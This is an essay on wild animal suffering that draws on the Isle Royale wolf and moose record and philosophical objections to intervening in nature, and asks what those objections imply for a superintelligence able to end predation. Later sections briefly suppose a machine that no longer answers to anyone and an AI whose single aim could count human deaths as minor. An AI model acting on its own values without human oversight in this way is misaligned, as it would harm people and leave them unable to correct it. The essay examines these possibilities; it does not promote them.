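Wolves crossed the ice from Canada to Isle Royale in the late 1940s. Their number reached 50 in 1980 and fell to 14 within two years, largely because people had accidentally brought in canine parvovirus, a dog disease. Wolves stayed scarce for most of the next decade or so, and the moose multiplied. By the winter of 1995 there were 2,400 moose and 15 wolves, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Watching Wolves On a Wild Ride*. In 1996 the worst winter in more than a century coincided with a tick outbreak and a food shortage, and the herd collapsed to about 500, according to the Isle Royale Wolf-Moose Project's *An Overview of the Study*.

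Wolves were present during this crash, so their presence alone does not prevent mass starvation. But there was only one wolf for every 160 moose, which is close to having no predators, and the outcome was much the same as in the 1930s. Duffy's claim holds if it means that moose starve when there are too few wolves to limit them.

Contrary to the claim about stability, the project's own analysis, *The Population Biology of Isle Royale Wolves and Moose*, finds that wolves make moose numbers less stable. In a typical year, wolves kill about one moose in ten, not counting calves under seven months. They kill the smallest share when moose are plentiful, which lets the herd grow further, and the largest share when moose are few, which shrinks it further. Over a wide range of densities, moose numbers do not tend to return to any particular level.

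The same analysis bears on another of Casal's points, that carnivores are nature's unintentional mercy killers because they spare their prey a slower death. Each extra percentage point of predation lowers the moose herd's growth by about one point, whereas a year of heavy predation would hardly affect the herd if wolves took only moose that were about to die anyway. The project also reports that wolves tend to pick moose likely to die of other causes, so some of their kills may be merciful, but many must be of animals that would otherwise have lived.

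*Ecological Studies of Wolves on Isle Royale*, the project's annual report for 2018–19, records a fall from 24 wolves in 2009 to two in 2016. Inbreeding was the main cause, but bad luck contributed. Three wolves, including a young female when females were scarce, fell into an old mine shaft and died. The last two were father and daughter, and also half-siblings. Ice bridges had become rarer as the climate warmed, so new wolves were unlikely to arrive on their own.

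The National Park Service's *Why Relocate Wolves to Isle Royale?* explains that doing nothing would have affected the wilderness least of the options considered, but that moose might then have exhausted their food and starved on a large scale. The agency, which had earlier let a bison drown in Yellowstone, chose to intervene and moved 19 wolves to the island in 2018 and 2019. It expected fewer moose to starve as a result, but this was conservation rather than a welfare intervention because its aim was to restore predation and protect the forest.

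By 2019 there were about 2,000 moose. Michigan Tech's *Isle Royale Winter Study* (2023) reported a sharp drop in their numbers. A year later Michigan Tech (2024) counted 30 wolves and 840 moose, and far fewer adult moose were starving. Michigan Tech's *Isle Royale Wolf Population Nears Historic High as Moose Numbers Plummet* (2026) gives the latest count of 37 wolves, the most since the late 1970s, and 524 moose. Wolves had killed about 24 per cent of the herd in a year. The winter survey found no calves for the first time since the study began.

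The Park Service had expected wolves to reduce the swings in moose numbers, but the herd has lost three-quarters of its members in seven years. The forest has not recovered either. Young balsam firs, which moose eat in winter, grew 2.7 centimetres in the last year measured, compared with about 20 in years when few moose browse them. The wolves' future is also uncertain, though CBS News reported in *Isle Royale wolves inbred but likely to survive, study shows* that researchers expect them to survive despite new inbreeding.

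The record bears less on McMahan's argument than Duffy supposed. It confirms that removing wolves and doing nothing else would be cruel to moose, as McMahan himself had said. It does not show what would happen if people removed wolves and also limited births, as his condition would require. Sagoff's figures for trout implied that early deaths fall only if births do. David Olivier, another participant in the discussion, noted that wolves, tigers and elephants have no predators of their own and yet do not overrun the land. That is true, but something else limits their numbers, and on Isle Royale hunger often limited the wolves. After 2006, when moose were scarce, one wolf pack after another failed.

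### Too unpredictable to improve?

The Isle Royale researchers compare the accuracy of their predictions with that of financial and long-term weather forecasts. They could explain the most important events only afterwards, including the parvovirus outbreak, the winter of 1996 and the arrival of a single Canadian wolf that revived the inbred packs. If two large species on one island are this hard to predict, redesigning whole ecosystems would seem rash.

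The philosophers Nicolas Delon and Duncan Purves developed this worry into an argument in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable* (2018). They accept that suffering in the wild gives people a reason to prevent it, and that people should intervene if they can do so without making matters worse. But they deny that anyone can know, now or in the foreseeable future, that a large intervention would meet that condition.

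Delon and Purves examine two proposals. Johannsen would use gene drives to lower the fertility of animals that have many young. Gene drives are genetic alterations designed to pass to nearly all of an animal's offspring and so spread through a population. David Pearce, a British advocate of using technology to abolish suffering, wants to reprogram predators so that they no longer hunt.

Their argument relies on the ecological concept of resilience. Many ecologists now think that an ecosystem can settle into any of several regimes. A lake, for example, may be clear and full of plants or murky with algae. Resilience is the amount of disturbance an ecosystem can absorb before it shifts to another regime. One source of resilience is redundancy, which means that several species play the same role, so others can fill in when one declines. If lynx ate plants, they would no longer keep down hares,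 and the ecosystem would have one fewer predator to fill in when another declined.

Lower fertility is risky for a similar reason. Small animals survive droughts and epidemics as populations by having many young, even though most individuals die. If they had only a few young, without becoming hardier, a bad year might wipe them out, and the animals that eat them would starve. Johannsen would feed the predators by engineering plants they can eat. Delon and Purves reply that cats hunt even when they are well fed, that the new plants might crowd out native ones, and that predators which ate plants would compete with their former prey. The gene drives could also have side effects that combine with one another, and climate change will alter the ecosystems before the plan is complete.

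They also argue that people whose intervention goes wrong have done harm, whereas people who leave nature alone have only allowed it. Anyone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it will want a large expected benefit before acting.

The ecological part of this argument is strong, but showing that an intervention might push a forest into a poorer state does not show that it would make the animals worse off. A resilient ecosystem tends to stay as it is, so if most of its animals die young and in pain, that will tend to continue. Delon and Purves admit that researchers have barely explored how an ecosystem's integrity affects the well-being of its animals. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has argued that habitat loss generally reduces suffering in the wild because it leaves fewer animals living there.

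The economist Tyler Cowen had raised a related objection, that people exterminated wolves across much of Europe, which spared many animals and caused no ecological disaster. Delon and Purves answer that nobody knows whether total suffering rose or fell. But the effects of leaving wolves in place are just as uncertain, so the uncertainty favours neither course. Delon and Purves concede that their argument may also count against large conservation projects, but say that other values, such as the health of ecosystems, may justify those projects. Their objection to intervention then depends on values like those Callicott and Hettinger defend, as well as on uncertainty.

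Some events are also easier to predict than others. Nobody foresaw the winter of 1996, but Murie foresaw the starvation of the 1930s from the state of the plants, and another researcher did the same before a smaller die-off around 1949. A manager who wanted to avoid famine among moose could have acted on those forecasts without knowing which year the herd would collapse.

Delon and Purves do not object to small interventions, such as freeing a deer from a fence. For anything larger they recommend adaptive management, a method conservationists already use, in which people try a change in one place, measure the results and revise the plan before extending it. They are tempted to think that even this method will never scale up to a global problem. The philosopher Catia Faria replies in *Animal Ethics in the Wild* (2022) that what is feasible depends partly on whether people try, and that research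 can expand what they can do.

*Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026), a direct reply to Delon and Purves, argues that research for the distant future is not enough while animals are suffering now. It holds that people may act on incomplete knowledge where the benefit to animals is large and the ecological risk relatively small. That rule would not permit anyone to reprogram lions. The paper disputes only how much people can do in the meantime, not Delon and Purves's main conclusion.

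### Welfare biology and Ng's mistake

Both sides want models that predict how a change would affect animals' well-being as well as their numbers. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a science for this purpose in *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995). Its questions would be which species can feel, whether their lives contain more enjoyment than suffering, and how people could improve them. Ng answered the second by arguing from evolution that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment. Horta and other writers on wild animal suffering took up this argument, and Horta cited Ng in the discussion of McMahan's essay.

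Ng applied economic reasoning to animals' feelings. Animals need a motive to survive and breed, and evolution supplies one by making success pleasant and failure painful. But feelings use up bodily resources, and intense feelings use disproportionately more than mild ones. Natural selection should therefore favour the combination of pleasure and pain that motivates the animal while using the fewest resources. Since failures far outnumber successes in most species, Ng concluded that total suffering would exceed total pleasure.

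In *Does Suffering Dominate Enjoyment in the Animal Kingdom?* (2019), Zach Groff and Ng himself reported an error in the model. Once they corrected it, the conclusion no longer followed, and either suffering or enjoyment could predominate.

Suppose, for example, that in an invented species one animal in ten succeeds and feels enjoyment of intensity E, while the other nine fail and each feel suffering of intensity S. To motivate the animals, E + S must reach some fixed amount. Because nine animals fail for each one that succeeds, the feelings use the fewest resources in total when failure is only mildly painful and success is very pleasant. If the resources a feeling uses rise with the square of its intensity, the total is proportional to E² + 9S², which is lowest when E = 9S. Total suffering, 9S, then equals total enjoyment. If resource use rises with the cube, E is only 3S, and there is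 three times as much suffering as enjoyment. If it rises with the power of 1.5, E is 81S, and there is nine times as much enjoyment as suffering.

Nobody knows which of these curves describes a real animal. Groff and Ng also found that a higher rate of failure can make average welfare better or worse, depending on the species, and they recommended a somewhat less pessimistic view of nature. Their correction removes one argument that most wild lives are bad, but it does not affect Horta's simpler argument that an animal eaten soon after it begins to feel has had little time to enjoy anything. The model also relies on Rolston's doubtful assumption that natural selection removes pain that serves no purpose.

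Only measuring actual animals could settle the matter, and that is harder than counting them. On Isle Royale, researchers know how many moose there are, how fast wolves kill them and how well the firs are growing. But they cannot tell from those figures whether the 524 moose of 2026, with plenty of wolves and less competition for food, have better lives than the 2,000 of 2019 did.

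## What these objections imply for a superintelligence

Callicott, Sagoff, Rolston and McMahan were not writing about AI. McMahan assumed only that science might one day advance far enough to end predation safely. In the National Humanities Center's discussion of his essay, a participant called Closet Puritan guessed that this would take robots to monitor the whole animal kingdom and kill any creature that evolved an unwanted trait. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, might end predation more gently. The implications for such an AI are mostly inferred, and the people who raised the objections might not accept all of them.

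### Writing that connects AI with wild animals

No environmental ethicist appears to have published an argument about whether a superintelligence should reduce wild animal suffering. Baum and Owe (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Environmental Ethics*, come closest, though they don't discuss predation. They describe themselves as environmental ethicists and note that a superintelligent AI might remake the world in very good or very bad ways. They argue that choosing the principles to build into advanced AI means choosing what world people want to create, and that environmental ethics should inform that choice.

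Cantrell, Martin and Ellis (2017), in *Designing Autonomy*, asked whether a machine could look after wild places. They imagined a "wildness creator", an AI that would sense and alter its surroundings to strengthen nonhuman influences and counter human ones. This is closer to Hettinger's ideal than to McMahan's, and Harvard's Graduate School of Design reports that the three do not advocate it as the solution. A commentary on the blog Inhabiting the Anthropocene, also titled *Designing Autonomy* (2017), raises the question of whether such a system could cull a species that became too common, or change its fertility. It also cites a reply by Galaz and Mouazen (2017), *‘New Wilderness’ Requires Algorithmic Transparency*, for the point that choosing the system's goal requires a value judgment.

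Most writing on AI and wild animals comes from people who favour intervention. In *Transformative AI and wild animals* (2025), Mal Graham predicts a sharper conflict with conservationists. Graham is strategy director of Wild Animal Initiative, which promotes research on wild animal welfare. Few large interventions are possible now, so the two camps have little to disagree about in practice. If advanced AI made many possible within a few years, they would have to settle a disagreement they can now avoid.

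In *If AGI goes well for humans, will it go well for (wild) animals?*, Graham's colleague Simon Eckerström Liedholm (2026) estimates about a 30 per cent chance that it will. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or surpasses people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Eckerström Liedholm expects such an AI to adopt roughly the values of an average person today, who pays little attention to suffering in the wild. Under the definition used for the estimate, things go well for animals only if their good experiences outweigh their bad ones and the ratio is clearly better than it is now. A holist would use a different measure, and might think things were going well if wolves were spreading.

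Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, thinks nearly everything depends on the superintelligence's values. If it cared about invertebrates, it could design ecosystems with little plant growth, where animals had simple nervous systems and few offspring. If it concluded that biological life was bad on balance, it might keep no ecosystems. Vaintrob and West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, doubt that anyone can plan for such worlds, which they expect to be so strange that the long-run value of most of today's projects should be treated as roughly zero.

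### Objections that rest on ignorance

Suppose, to simplify, that a superintelligence can edit wolves to live on plants and keep deer numbers steady with contraception, without making errors or burdening people. David Pearce's website, HedWeb, already pairs these ideas in slides from 2026, which discuss whether Darwinian life should be "reprogrammed or retired" and present fertility regulation as the alternative to starvation and predation.

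The practical objections are much weaker in this case. Duffy and Everett both warned that prey without predators would outgrow their food supply, but here the superintelligence limits births. Delon and Purves require that intervening not make matters worse. The plan also meets that condition, so their argument gives no reason to oppose it.

They might reply that ecosystems depend partly on chance, which no amount of intelligence can foresee. But the machine could respond to changes without predicting them, as a thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather. It could count the deer every week and adjust the dose, and it would have to intervene more often in a less predictable forest.

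The superintelligence could also never stop intervening, because it would have to change the contraceptive whenever deer evolved resistance. McMahan's answer to Camilo already implied permanent supervision. "Inhabiting the Anthropocene" describes a similar contest between the wildness creator and the species it manages, some of which might evolve ways to get it to improve their habitat.

The amount of intervention would probably grow too. The philosopher David Benatar pointed out in the National Humanities Center's discussion that herbivores would still suffer injury and disease even if contraceptives in the water kept them from multiplying, and that more of them would live long enough to suffer from old age. A superintelligence that protected deer from wolves to reduce suffering would therefore also have reason to treat the deer's arthritis, and to kill them painlessly when treatment failed.

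Better ecological prediction would also leave gaps in our knowledge of animal welfare. Graham notes that nobody knows how to measure welfare in most wild animals, or even to what extent they are sentient. Graham expects AI to speed up modelling sooner than experiments on live animals, so for some years it might predict deer numbers very well but not how the deer feel. An AI that relied on bad data would give bad advice even if it had good values.

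Saying that the machine makes no errors assumes that it has solved this problem. The people deciding whether to let it proceed could not assume that, because for years a machine that was wrong about what wolves feel on a diet of plants might look just like one that was right. They could meet Delon and Purves's condition only if they had good grounds to trust the machine, so the objection from ignorance would be more about their ignorance of the machine than their ignorance of the forest.

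### The good of the ecosystem

The holist objection does not depend on human ignorance, so a more capable machine does not weaken it. A forest where wolves graze and a machine regulates births has lost the integrity that Leopold wanted to preserve, even if it runs smoothly. A superintelligence could carry out remedies like those Sagoff proposed as satire, and someone who cared about both animals and ecosystems would then have to choose between them.

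The choice would not always be so stark. In the National Humanities Center's discussion, Paula Casal suggested that people with divine powers could put sedatives in predators' saliva and endorphins, the body's own painkillers, in the blood of their prey. Wolves would hunt as before and the forest would be unharmed, so a holist would have little reason to object. A superintelligence might have to release the endorphins only when the prey could no longer escape, since a deer that felt no pain might not struggle. This would relieve the pain of being eaten but would not prevent early deaths.

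Holism would also allow a superintelligence to intervene in nature. If the good of the ecosystem is what matters, the machine could shoot surplus deer or return wolves to places that lost them, whatever the individual animals felt. If it took Callicott's 1980 essay literally, it might also decide that there were far too many people. Callicott's later rule that closer communities come first avoids this conclusion, but it is unclear which communities a machine belongs to. Its builders would therefore have to specify that people come first instead of relying on the theory to imply it.

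Individualism has a similar problem. Eckerström Liedholm warns of a "tyranny of the tiny", in which an AI that added up the welfare of all animals would consider the death of every human a small loss compared with the benefit of improving the lives of copepods, which are tiny and extremely numerous crustaceans. Either theory could be dangerous if it were a very powerful machine's only aim.

Callicott's reworded land ethic judges disturbances by their normal scales in space and time, so it gives grounds for objecting to how fast and how widely the wolves changed. It gives weaker grounds for objecting to the result, since evolution has already turned one bear, the giant panda, into an animal that lives almost entirely on bamboo. A patient superintelligence could alter wolves one valley at a time over a hundred thousand years, and it is hard to see how this version of the land ethic could then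 count against the change. The long wait would be a serious obstacle for people in a hurry to end predation, but it might not be for a machine.

### Wildness under a flawless manager

Hettinger's objection grows stronger as the machine gets better at managing nature. While it still misses some animals and misjudges others, much of nature remains independent of it. If it managed perfectly, nothing would be independent, because even the deer it left alone would live as they do only because it had decided not to change anything.

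Hettinger allows small acts of mercy, such as shooting a dying elk, because each reduces naturalness only slightly. That works for park rangers, who come across few dying elk. A superintelligence could find every one of them, along with the hungry fawns and sick voles. Each act might pass Hettinger's test, but together they would put the whole forest under management. To prevent that, he would have to apply the test to the machine's policy as a whole and limit how many animals it could help, even though the animals beyond the limit would suffer just as much.

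Hettinger defines naturalness as freedom from human influence. A machine's influence surely counts as human if people built the machine and chose its aims. Part of what Hettinger feared was people being in charge of everything. They no longer would be if the machine had long since stopped answering to anyone, but the wolves would be no more independent. Rolston, discussing proposals to manage the planet, did not oppose "more intelligent intervention", but he wanted human society to rest on a natural world with its own health and integrity. The wolf and deer plan would leave no such world, even though it is very intelligent.

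Chris Desopoulos, a commenter on McMahan's essay, asked whether it was wise to turn the world into "a hall of mirrors", in which people met only their own values. McMahan replied that even if a world without any suffering would be impoverished, removing one source of suffering would not impoverish it. This is convincing when people can remove only one or two sources. A superintelligence might remove most of them within a few decades, so McMahan would need to say where it should stop.

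Rolston's claim that a world with predation is the only one possible under Earth's natural givens is weaker, because a superintelligence could make another. He might answer that such a world would not be natural, but then his claim would show only that nature could not have produced it, which is no reason against making it. His account of systemic value is stronger. If a superintelligence kept deer fast by editing their genes, Rolston could still object that it was preserving the products of evolution while ending the process that created them.

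### Persson's case for waiting

In the National Humanities Center's discussion, the philosopher Ingmar Persson agreed that nature would be better with less predation, other things being equal. But he thought that people would probably always discover better methods later ("It seems that we will forever remain in this position"), and that acting early could rule those methods out. If people exterminate carnivores, for example, they cannot later turn them into herbivores by subtle genetic engineering. He recommended piecemeal reform instead of utopian planning, as Karl Popper had for societies.

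McMahan agreed that people should be careful about irreversible steps and might keep some Siberian tigers indefinitely. But he replied that "what counts as piecemeal will vary with our capacities", so a change that would be reckless now might be a modest step for people who knew much more. The reply is persuasive if the problem with large steps is that people make mistakes they cannot correct. It doesn't answer someone who objects to the size of the change itself, because turning a continent's wolves into grazers would be just as large a change whoever did it.

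Persson's "forever" also requires that waiting always remain worthwhile. Suppose predation causes an amount of suffering S each year, and waiting another year would improve the final result by G. Waiting is worthwhile only while G is greater than S. G may be large at first, but it falls toward zero as methods approach the best possible, while S stays the same. A machine that already makes no errors has little to gain from better technique. Persson said that an omnipotent and omniscient being should try to bring about the best possible world, and warned only against acting as though one were such a being.

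The machine could also make some changes reversible by storing the wolves' genes or leaving a few packs unedited. Genes might not be enough, because social animals learn much of their behaviour from one another, as the philosopher Lori Gruen noted in the same discussion. A wolf bred from stored cells after a century might have no pack to teach it to hunt.

Persson's argument holds up best when it concerns values. More capable technology does not settle whether ending predation is right, and a machine that worked perfectly would still carry out a mistaken aim. Eckerström Liedholm worries that advanced AI could make present values permanent, which would be bad for animals if people kept ignoring them. A defender of wolves could likewise worry about AI making McMahan's values permanent. Waiting would give people time to change their minds, though wolves would go on killing deer in the meantime.

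### Telling a machine not to help

Once help is free and safe, an interventionist can say that refusing it is also a choice. A government that forbids a superintelligence to edit wolves knows that they will go on tearing deer apart and that one instruction would have stopped them. McMahan made a similar point about the objection that intervening is playing God. He said that people who raise it condemn deliberate acts but excuse others that foreseeably have the same effects. He also observed that nobody would let people burn in a forest fire so that elk could have new plants to eat.

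Companies that build AI already have to decide how to treat inaction. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI, Claude, to behave, includes a few absolute prohibitions. These restrict Claude's own actions but don't require it to stop others from causing the same harms, so Claude can always comply by refusing. Anthropic adds that refusing too often has serious downsides. Eckerström Liedholm notes that the document also refers to animal welfare, but it doesn't follow that Claude should stop wolves from killing prey.

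A holist can agree that leaving the wolves alone is a choice but deny that it is wrong, because it favors a living forest over a managed herd. Callicott would add that people rescue one another from fires as members of a human community, to which deer do not belong. McMahan would answer that being eaten hurts the deer just as much whatever community it belongs to. Until now, opponents of intervention could also argue that stopping the wolves would leave the deer to starve. In this case, they would have to say that the hunt is worth the deer's suffering even though ending it would require no sacrifice.
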